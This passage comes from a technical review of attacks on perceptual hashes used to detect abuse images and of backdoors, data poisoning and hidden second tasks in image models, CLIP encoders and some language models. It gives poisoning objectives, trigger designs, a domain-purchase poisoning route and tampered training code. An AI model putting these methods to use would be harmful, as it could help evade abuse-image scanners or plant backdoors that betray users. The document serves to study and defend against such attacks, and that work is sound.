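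| Forced match | PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | 2 million | 0.19 | 83% |
| Forced match | PDQ | Prokos and colleagues | 600,000 | 0.42 | 100% |
| Forced match | All three | Madden and colleagues | Up to 5,000 | Below 0.1 | 0% |

The results on forced matches differ because Prokos and colleagues used more than a hundred times as many queries as Madden and colleagues and accepted far more damage to the picture. Madden and colleagues still got no forced matches when they relaxed the target from 10% of the hash to 30%, so their strict definition of a match doesn't explain the difference.

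The success rate of PDQ evasion depends heavily on how many bits an attack must change. The recommended threshold of 30 bits is about 12% of the hash, so a copy would escape long before 30% of its bits had changed. When Madden and colleagues required a change of only 10%, their best attack succeeded with 64% of the pictures, under the same limits on queries and distortion. A service using the recommended threshold should expect a success rate nearer to 64% than to 1%. The 1% applies to a service with a very loose threshold, such as the 83 bits that Hooda and colleagues used.

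The PhotoDNA evasion result contradicts the paper's general conclusion, since the attack's 92% success rate exceeds what Prokos and colleagues had achieved with more queries and more distortion.

A limit of 5,000 queries might be realistic for a secret hash function on a company's server. But anyone can download PDQ and query it indefinitely, and client-side scanning would put the hash function on the attacker's phone. An attacker who has the formula for PhotoDNA isn't limited to queries.

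Madden and colleagues attribute the robustness they found partly to jitter. Tiny changes to a picture flip a few hash bits more or less at random, which makes it hard for a black-box attacker to work out which way to change the picture. They propose adding more jitter by deliberately flipping some of the bits. Flipping 10% of them reduced the best evasion rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. They don't report how many ordinary copies the scanner would then miss. In PDQ, about 26 of the 256 bits would be wrong before anybody had edited the picture, which is nearly the recommended limit of 30 for a match.

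The limits are also getting easier to meet. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to guide an automated search for better attack programs. On 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the resulting programs forced matches at least about as often as existing black-box attacks, with substantially fewer queries and less distortion. The search improved a combined score for success, queries and distortion by 38.3% for PDQ and 41.2% for NeuralHash, but by only 8.1% for PhotoDNA. These figures don't show whether forced matches are now practical within 5,000 queries, because a combined score can't be converted back into a success rate, but they do make a fixed query limit a poor basis for a security claim.

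### Recovering pictures from hashes

Organisations share hashes partly because they consider it safe. Microsoft described PhotoDNA's hashes as irreversible, and NCMEC tells users of Take It Down that nobody can recreate their pictures from the hashes.

Hawkes and colleagues tested this by training an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, then having it draw the faces in other portraits from their hashes. Training took 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The results were inexact but often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background. Judging by eye, the team found PhotoDNA's hashes the most revealing. PDQ's also gave recognisable features, and NeuralHash was vulnerable too, even though its hashes have only 96 bits.

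Madden and colleagues object that a generator trained only on portraits will produce a plausible portrait from any input. Their own generator did reasonably well on faces but failed on a varied collection of animals and vehicles. The structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original fell from 0.57 for faces to 0.41 for the varied pictures with PhotoDNA, and from 0.44 to 0.26 with PDQ. They say even the best faces were too vague to identify anyone. However, an earlier version of their paper, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, concluded that images can be reconstructed from their hashes.

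The objection is fair, but it offers limited comfort to the people in the pictures. Someone who steals a list of hashes of intimate images already knows what kind of picture to expect, which helps in much the same way as training a generator on portraits. Deryck and colleagues have also recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA hash, using mathematical optimisation that exploits weaknesses in the function itself. Nobody has shown that a sharp picture can be recovered from a PhotoDNA or PDQ hash. Hawkes and colleagues still recommend handling hashes almost as carefully as the original images, and matching them through cryptographic protocols so that neither side has to reveal its hashes.

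### Training a hash with guarantees

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that no change below a given size can alter the result, whatever method the attacker uses.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, built the first perceptual hash with such a guarantee. They trained a neural network to reproduce the hashes of an existing system, such as PhotoDNA or PDQ, while minimising

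$$L = L_{\text{evasion}} + \lambda L_{\text{collision}} + \mu L_{\text{func}}.$$

The evasion term is an upper bound on how far the network's hash can be from the correct one under the worst permitted change to the image. The collision term penalises the network when a permitted change could bring the hashes of two different images within the matching threshold. The last term keeps the bounds from becoming too loose to be useful early in training, and its weight $\mu$ then falls to zero.

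A program calculates these limits by following a range of values through the network instead of a single value. If an input can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, and a neuron doubles it and replaces negative results with 0, the output must lie between 0 and 4. The next layer starts from that range. The ranges tend to grow at every layer, so the network has to learn weights that keep them narrow.

Yang and colleagues trained a network to imitate PhotoDNA on everyday photographs. They could certify that no change of up to 8 brightness steps per value would let any test picture escape detection. With ordinary adversarial training, which shows the network attacked pictures but does not itself prove robustness, that guarantee held for 0.01% of the pictures. Their network also handled innocent edits somewhat better than PhotoDNA and PDQ did.

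However, the photographs were only 64 by 64 pixels. The guarantee against forced matches is even narrower, because the calculation was feasible only for a four-layer network and 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. It covered 95.4% of those test pictures at PDQ's loose threshold of 90, and only against collisions with one another. For photographs, the team had to rely on testing with actual attacks. Using changes well beyond the certified size, these attacks forced collisions for 19% of the pictures, compared with 90% for a network without the protection.

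A service that wanted these guarantees would also have to replace its hash function. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues propose a more modest repair for hashes based on the discrete cosine transform, such as PDQ. They report that it resists both white-box and black-box attacks better than CertPHash does, but they have not proved any guarantee.

### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a system that protects an existing deep hash without retraining it. Before a platform publishes a picture, it "hardens" the picture by making small changes that move it away from the matching boundary. When somebody later uploads a possible copy, the platform adds random noise to both pictures and compares them, repeats this many times, and accepts the majority result.

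The second part is a version of randomised smoothing, a standard way of getting guarantees for a model without looking inside it. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and let $p$ be a cautious estimate of the probability that a noisy comparison gives a match. Suppose that an attacker alters the uploaded picture by $\delta$, whose size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the Euclidean distance over all pixel values. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case the probability of a match falls to

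$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The majority result can't change as long as this stays above one half, so the system is safe against every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a match probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.128. If only half the comparisons match, the radius is zero.

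Sun and colleagues tested eight deep hashes, including NeuralHash and two CertPHash networks that imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ. They did not test PhotoDNA or PDQ themselves. The table gives averages over the eight hashes and three attack sizes.

| | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 98.6% | 20.6% | None for six of the eight |
| With smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
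| With smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

The white-box average combines very different results across attack sizes. DualShield stopped nearly all of the smallest attacks and let 4.6% of the middle-sized ones through. The middle size is a typical change of 0.1 per value, the limit Madden and colleagues had set. Attacks twice that size succeeded 30.8% of the time but obviously damaged the picture. The black-box attackers had only 1,500 queries, so the 1.3% gives little idea of what an attacker with more queries could do.

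The imitation of PDQ shouldn't really count among the eight hashes. It matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield, so it would be useless as a scanner however well it resisted evasion. It may have been trained on handwritten digits, like the PDQ imitation in the CertPHash experiments, and therefore worked poorly on photographs. Leaving it out raises the average white-box success rate with DualShield from 11.8% to 13.5%, so the improvement is still large.

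The certified radius is too small to cover some changes that nobody would notice. The pictures are 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by a single brightness step is a change of about 3.5, nearly twelve times the radius. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, it would be about 1.7. Turning one black pixel white is also enough to fall outside the guarantee.

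The figure of 0.3 also comes more from the test's settings than from the hashes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 5,000 noisy comparisons, the method can certify a radius of at most 0.2993, even if every comparison matches, and seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this maximum only to about 0.36, and stronger noise would make genuine copies harder to recognise.

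The guarantee also doesn't cover cropping or rotation, and the repair can make detection worse after such edits. With the repair, the share of copies that escaped detection after mild, innocent edits rose from 0.5% to 23.6% for SSCD, a network that Facebook's researchers trained for copy detection. An evader whose sophisticated attacks no longer work might therefore succeed with an ordinary photo editor.

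The more effective half of DualShield, hardening a picture before it is published, can't be used for illegal material, because other people made and circulated the abuse images before any curator knew of them. With smoothing alone, white-box attacks succeed 43.8% of the time and black-box attacks succeed almost as often as before. Smoothing also adds noise to both the listed picture and the uploaded one, but most services don't have the listed pictures, because hash lists are meant to let them avoid storing abuse images. A curator could instead supply hashes of many noisy copies, but the method uses 100 comparisons to reach a decision and 5,000 more to certify it, so the list would become much longer.

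All of these repairs depend on the supplier being honest. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the hash model, the threshold or the defence, and CertPHash's guarantees apply to altered pictures. A supplier who hides a second task in a model doesn't need altered pictures. If a network gives every photograph of one person nearly the same hash, small changes to those photographs may well not change the hash, and the network can then pass an evasion test perfectly. A collision test could expose the hidden task, but only if it happened to include photographs of that person.

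## Image classifiers trained to obey a trigger

Research on planted triggers began with image classifiers. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends the design and training images to a contractor. The customer tests the finished network on images the contractor has never seen and accepts it if it is accurate enough. Gu and colleagues showed that a dishonest contractor can pass this test with a network that misclassifies almost any picture containing a trigger.

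### Digits and traffic signs

The first experiments used handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added the trigger, changed the labels and retrained the network. In one version, they trained the network to classify each digit with the trigger as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4, and it did so more than 99% of the time. Its error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the altered images.

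They then used 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a picture the size of a Post-it note, and they trained the network to classify any stop sign carrying it as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
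| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. These early backdoors barely changed average accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs by 4 to 12 points, which a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately.

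Many customers download a trained network and retrain it for their own task. To test whether a backdoor survives this, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, replacing its last layers and keeping the earlier ones. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. For a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form.

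The backdoor survived because some neurons in the layers the customer kept responded only to the trigger. Multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before release cut accuracy to 45.1% on Swedish signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on signs without it. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

### The training objective

Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with weights $\theta$, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ the target class and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker wants weights that minimise

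$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t)\big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards the answer $t$ whenever the trigger is present. A contractor can minimise this sum directly. Someone who can only contribute data gets the same effect by adding triggered images with the label $t$. Training averages the loss over all examples, so in this case $\lambda$ is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones.

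Two figures describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it, is

$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big],$$

the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they contain the trigger. Some researchers also count images that belong to the target class anyway, which inflates the rate.

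Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker copies 100 pictures that don't show birds, pastes a small white square into one corner of each copy, and labels the copies "bird". About 1% of the enlarged set is poisoned.

A common loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the listed label. Partway through training, the network might give the right label a probability of 0.95 on a typical clean picture, for a loss of 0.05. It might give "bird" a probability of only 0.01 on a dog with a white square, for a loss of 4.6. The 10,000 clean pictures then contribute about 513 to the total loss and the 100 poisoned ones about 461. One per cent of the pictures produces nearly half of the loss, so training changes the weights strongly to fit them. The network could memorise each of the 100 pictures, but a single rule about the white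 square they share fits them all.

If the customer tests the network on 2,000 new pictures, 200 per class, and it gets 1,900 right, its clean accuracy is 95%, which a network without a backdoor might also reach. If the attacker adds the square to the 1,800 pictures without birds and the network classifies 1,746 of them as birds, the attack success rate is 97%. The customer's test can't reveal this because none of the test pictures contains the square. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a patch of three by three pixels in full colour can take $2^{216}$ forms, so detection tools search for triggers by calculation.

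### Fewer poisoned images

In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues reported success when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed far fewer poisoned images. They assumed an attacker who can add a few pictures but knows nothing about the network or the rest of the data, such as an employee on a data-collection team. They tested the attack on a face recognition system, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

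In the simplest attack, the attackers added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data, labeled with another person's name. In all ten trials, the system then identified that photograph, and new noisy versions of it, as the second person. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

A trigger that works on anybody's face takes more examples. With 57 pictures of faces wearing digitally added sunglasses, the attack success rate was around 90%. Those 57 pictures are only about one in 10,000 of the pictures in the dataset, but they equal more than a tenth of the number for an average person, which is about 470.

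Real glasses worked less reliably. Five volunteers wore them in front of a camera. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the trigger to work in every photograph of two volunteers. For the other three, it still failed in some photographs with 200 poisoned images.

### Correct labels and fainter triggers

Anyone who checks a picture of a dog labeled "bird" can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000, then ranked the set by loss using a small classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

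Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by leaving every label correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version that controlled how a classifier labelled one chosen test image. The attack took one poisoned image when the victim retrained an existing network and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

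Backdoors are harder to plant this way. If an attacker simply adds the trigger to real birds, the network can recognise the birds by their shape without learning the trigger. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class like this, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes they tried. They solved the problem by making the birds harder for the network to recognise, so that it had to rely more on the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each bird slightly towards another class. The other added a small adversarial change that misled a separate classifier. People still saw birds in the altered images.

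Later attackers needed to know less. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, required only examples of the target class. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, designed their trigger without any images at all. They looked for the pattern $\delta$, with every value between −1 and 1, that maximises

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how pixels vary together in natural images. The expression is large when the pattern changes an image in a way that natural images rarely vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so under a simple model of that tendency the best pattern is a checkerboard that brightens one pixel and darkens the next.

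Poisoning 20 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, gave an attack success rate of up to 95.72% at a strength of 10 out of 255 brightness steps. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, poisoning 520 images gave a success rate of over 83%. Those images are 0.4% of the training set, the figure the paper gives, but about 40% of the target class, and an outsider would struggle to supply that many of a class's pictures.

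Some attackers change only the labels, not the images. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to find possible triggers among features that already occur in some pictures. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1%.

A trigger can also be fainter during training than when the attacker uses it. Chen and colleagues mixed a fixed pattern of random noise into 115 training faces at 20% strength, which people hardly notice. On new faces, the attack succeeded 54% of the time at the same strength and 97% of the time at 50% strength. Other triggers have no fixed pattern, such as a slight warp of the whole picture, which changes different pixels in every image.

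### Poisoning models trained on web images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions instead of hand-labelled examples. It has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into an embedding and a text encoder that does the same for words. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption more similar. To classify a picture without further training, a program compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

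In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on 3 million captioned web pictures. They added a small patch to 300 of the pictures (0.01%) and gave those pictures captions that mentioned the target. The attack succeeded about 50% of the time.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% with the same share of poisoned pictures. They probably did better because they wrote captions like the sentences the classifier uses, while Carlini and Terzis took captions from the training set. Huang and colleagues also tried subtler triggers on two kinds of image encoder, the older ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

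| Trigger | Share of pictures poisoned | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (transformer) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Patch, original captions kept | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Faint cartoon over the picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Slight warp | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |

Triggers that are harder to spot work less reliably across different networks. These models were also weak, classifying only 15% to 17% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

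Larger models may not be safer from backdoors, and adding clean training data doesn't reliably weaken a poisoning attack. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pictures worked almost equally well whether the training set had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75 poisoned pictures, the success rate fell once the set passed a million. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a network with 1 million parameters and always worked on one with 30 million. Text models show a similar pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

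Models that answer questions about pictures are vulnerable too. In *Phantasia* (2026), a triggered model describes what is in the picture but answers a question the attacker chose in advance. Fine-tuning on 1,000 poisoned examples made the attack work 73% of the time for visual questions but only 20% of the time for captions. Using 3,000 examples hardly improved either figure.

For hashing, the embeddings matter more than the labels. Carlini and Terzis measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Pairs of unrelated pictures averaged about 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees), and pairs with the trigger averaged 0.78 (about 39 degrees). If random hyperplanes were used to turn these embeddings into 96-bit hashes, unrelated pictures would differ in about 45 bits and triggered ones in about 21, which is still far from an exact match.

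### Backdoored encoders

An attacker who controls the encoder itself can bring the embeddings much closer. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, started with a clean encoder $f$ and trained a backdoored copy $f'$. They needed a collection of unlabelled pictures $x$, a trigger $e$ and one reference picture $r$ from the target class, such as a truck. For a single target, their method minimises

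$$-\operatorname*{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $x\oplus e$ is a picture with the trigger added. The first term makes every triggered picture look like the truck to the encoder. The second keeps the truck's own embedding in place, so that a classifier built later will still recognise it. The third keeps ordinary pictures where they were. Without the second term, the attack success rate in one test fell from 99.7% to 59.2%. Without the third, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50% and the attack failed as well.

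The customer then trains a classifier on the encoder's output using only clean data. With an encoder that Google had released, the attack success rate was between 98.9% and 100% on three tasks, and clean accuracy did not fall. With CLIP's image encoder, the success rate was at least 99.3%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points. The attacker needs a reference picture that the customer's classifier will recognise. Three truck pictures used separately gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%, while using all three together gave 99.2%.

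A deep hash built on a backdoored encoder should inherit the backdoor, because a picture containing the trigger would get nearly the same embedding as the reference picture, and so a similar hash. Other researchers have planted backdoors directly in hashing models.

Jia and colleagues left the encoder unchanged while training the classifier. Customers often retrain the whole network instead, which can erase a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% after full retraining.

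One backdoor attack survives a customer's retraining of the encoder. The attacker first retrains several copies of the encoder, as a customer might, and searches for a trigger that works on these copies but not on the original. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the customer's likely task and the backdoor, and finally trains it to stop responding to the trigger. When the customer retrains the encoder on clean data, the response returns, with success rates of up to 97%. The attacker has to guess the kind of task and the target class, and needs some similar pictures.

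The advantage over earlier attacks varies between tests. In a test on aerial photographs where the attacker and the customer used different datasets, the trigger made the classifier label 87.5% of pictures of other things "parking lot", compared with 17.9% for the best earlier attack. In a tumour-detection test on images from several hospitals, the classifier labelled 91.9% of triggered images "no tumour", but that figure includes images of healthy tissue. Among images that did show tumours, the trigger changed the label for 71.8%, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier attack, and the margins of error overlap.

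### How an attacker gets access

Jia and colleagues point out that anyone can download a clean encoder, add a backdoor and republish it. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of 39 trained networks. They found 22 linked entries without a checksum, which lets users verify a download. One widely used network didn't match its listed checksum, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Customers can't easily check the training data either because, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes, encoder suppliers often don't release it.

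An attacker can poison web data without access to the model. Large image-text datasets are often lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that appear in such a list and put new pictures at the old addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pictures, would cost about $60. This would give the attacker 40,000 pictures, far more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used. The attacker controls only the pictures, so they have to find links whose captions already suit the attack.

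This kind of poisoning works better against some scanners than others. A hash or classifier built on a public encoder inherits whatever that encoder learned from the web. A classifier trained on confirmed abuse images is harder for outsiders to poison, because few organisations are allowed to hold such images. The more likely attackers in that case are the supplier and its staff, who don't need to keep the number of poisoned images small.

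A working trigger doesn't prove that anybody planted it. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a public dataset of about 3 million. They reconstructed one cake trigger from their own CLIP model and another from a publicly released one. The triggers worked 92% and 99% of the time when pasted onto ordinary pictures. Part of that success may come from the reconstruction, since a carefully calculated patch can also fool a network that has no backdoor. Still, the repeated cake pictures had much the same form as a poisoning attack, even though Huang and colleagues consider them an accident.

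## Image classifiers that secretly perform a second task

A backdoor trigger usually forces one label, whatever the picture shows, but it can also switch a network to a different task whose answer depends on the picture. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, built a model that normally counts the people in a photograph but looks for specific individuals when a particular pixel is switched off.

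### Counting faces and naming them

The model has five outputs, for counts of one, two, three, four, and five or more people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained it on 22,424 photographs tagged with the names of the people in them, and picked four people with more than 90 photographs each. When the pixel is off, four of the outputs each stand for one of these people, and the remaining output means that none of them is present. Anyone who knows which output stands for which person can identify them from what looks like a head count.

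The backdoor hardly affected counting, which was 86.9% accurate versus 87.3% without it. Accuracy at identifying the four people rose from 4% to 62%. That is high for a network designed for counting, but it doesn't measure how often the model would mistake a stranger for one of the four. In a crowd where few people are targets, such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct identifications.

An attacker could read the answers from published attendance figures without access to the model. But to switch off the pixel, the attacker also needs some control over the camera or the software that handles its pictures.

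### Changing the training code

The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model. They change only the code that computes the loss, for example in an open-source library that the victim uses. In the three popular libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at, the automated tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

For each batch of pictures, the altered code computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$. It then makes copies with the trigger, labels them for the second task and computes their loss $\ell_{m^*}$. The training program receives a mixture of the two,

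$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_m + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{m^*},$$

and updates the weights as usual. To label the copies, the code has to know who is in each picture, so it must find the names in the files or run a face recogniser of its own.

A contractor planting a trigger can try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't. The code therefore calculates $\alpha$ during training. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. If $g$ and $g^*$ are the gradients of the two losses, the code picks the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that minimises

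$$\lVert \alpha g + (1-\alpha) g^* \rVert^2.$$

Suppose the gradients are at right angles, with length 1 for counting and 3 for identification. With equal weights, a small training step would reduce the identification loss nine times as fast as the counting loss. The formula gives $\alpha = 0.9$, and both losses then fall at the same rate.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared this automatic balancing with fixed weights on a model that reads two-digit numbers. One trigger makes the model add the digits and another makes it multiply them, so given 73 it outputs 10 or 21. With automatic balancing, the model was 96.0% accurate at reading, 95.2% at adding and 95.5% at multiplying. With equal fixed weights, it was 94.5%, 93.1% and 94.0% accurate. Balancing improved accuracy only a little here, so its main value is that the attacker doesn't have to guess the weights in advance.

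The altered code has to run the network an extra time for the second task, which changes the sequence of calculations in each training step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing that sequence with a signed reference copy at every step. This could protect customers who train their own models with other people's code, but not those who buy a finished model from a dishonest supplier.

### A network hidden in the order of the weights

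The face counter uses its weights in the same order for both tasks. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) instead hid a second network that appears only when someone rearranges the weights. For example, a layer's weights might change from (0.2, −1.3, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, −1.3). Each weight now multiplies a different input, so the layer computes something else.

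A secret key, which can be as short as a password, determines the new order of the weights in every layer. During training, the program runs the network in its public order on the public task and in its secret order on the secret task, then adjusts the shared weights to reduce the sum of the two losses. Guo and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, and also trained one network on four tasks with four keys. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

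| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| All four tasks | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |
| One task only, better disguised | 93.35 | 68.22 | 97.87 | 97.83 |
| All four tasks, better disguised | 90.04 | 65.81 | 96.75 | 97.11 |

The disguise matters because ResNet-50 normally stores statistics about its internal values, and each arrangement needs its own set. The extra sets would reveal the hidden tasks. The networks in the last two rows use a kind of layer that stores no such statistics. With that layer, hiding several tasks lowers accuracy more, but hiding one still lowers it by less than a point in most cases.

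The sender must control training, and the receiver needs the key and a copy of the weights. The receiver uses the key to rearrange the weights, runs the network on chosen pictures and reads its outputs as the secret task's labels. The method suits the scenario that Guo and colleagues describe, in which a spy smuggles a company's private model out inside a public one. It is less suited to watching people who use the public model, because the network performs the secret task only after its weights are rearranged. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that, for this, the attacker's code would have to run alongside the model and change its weights while it was in use.

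An inspector who suspects a particular secret task could look for an arrangement of the network's weights that performs it. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof uses specially constructed simple models, so it doesn't show that every real network is a hard case. But a single layer of ResNet-50 can have more than $10^{152{,}000}$ arrangements, which is far too many to try one by one.

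Finding an arrangement of a network's weights that performs a second task would be weak evidence that someone had hidden a second network there. Guo and colleagues took a network trained only on CIFAR-100 and rearranged its weights to resemble those of a CIFAR-10 network. The rearranged network classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for a network trained on both tasks. A short key that produced a working second network would be much stronger evidence that someone had hidden it. Such a key needs only a few hundred bits, while an arrangement found by matching weights this way can take about 500,000 bits to write down for one large layer.

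### Model hijacking

An attacker whose only access is contributing training data can also add a second task to a classifier. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) made other people's classifiers perform a task for the attacker. This saves the attacker the cost of running a model and could make the owner appear responsible for an illegal service.

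The attacker first pairs the labels of the two tasks. In a classifier of objects, "aeroplane" might stand for the digit 0 and "car" for 1. Adding pictures of digits with these labels would work, but the owner would notice them. Salem and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to disguise them. It combines an ordinary picture $x_o$ with a picture $x_h$ from the attacker's task, and produces a picture $x_c$ that minimises

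$$\lVert x_c - x_o\rVert + \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_h)\rVert,$$

where $F$ gives the features that an unrelated, publicly available network extracts. The result looks roughly like the ordinary picture to a person, but to a network it resembles the digit.

Once the owner has trained and released the classifier, the attacker disguises a new digit in the same way, submits it and translates the resulting label back into a digit. A CIFAR-10 classifier hijacked this way identified the disguised digits with 99% accuracy, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.5 points. Undisguised digits got the right label only about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so the owner wouldn't discover the second task by submitting ordinary digits.

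The attack worked less well with harder hidden tasks. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained to also sort faces by make-up, smile and open mouth was 73.7% accurate at it and lost 3.8 points on its own task. The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. The digit task took 10,000 disguised pictures, or 17% of the training set, and the face task took 40,000, or 44%. The checkerboard trigger needed only 20 pictures in the same training set, because the network has to learn just one rule to force a label but needs a whole training set to learn a new task.

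Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Osmosis Distillation*, reduced the number of pictures to 50 per class by using dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic pictures from which a network can learn much of the same material. Accuracy was above 96% on hidden tasks with ten classes and above 64% on those with 100. However, those pictures make up the victim's whole training set, so the saving is smaller than it sounds. The hidden task still worked when the victim mixed in real pictures, but its accuracy fell sharply once these exceeded 70% of the data. The victim also has to accept a weak model. In one test, the hijacked network classified only 68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, although honest distilled data would have given a similar result.

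A hidden second task can also enter a model through a downloaded task vector, a set of weight changes that users add to give the model a new skill. *BADTV* (2025) reports success rates above 80% for a hijacking task carried by such a vector.

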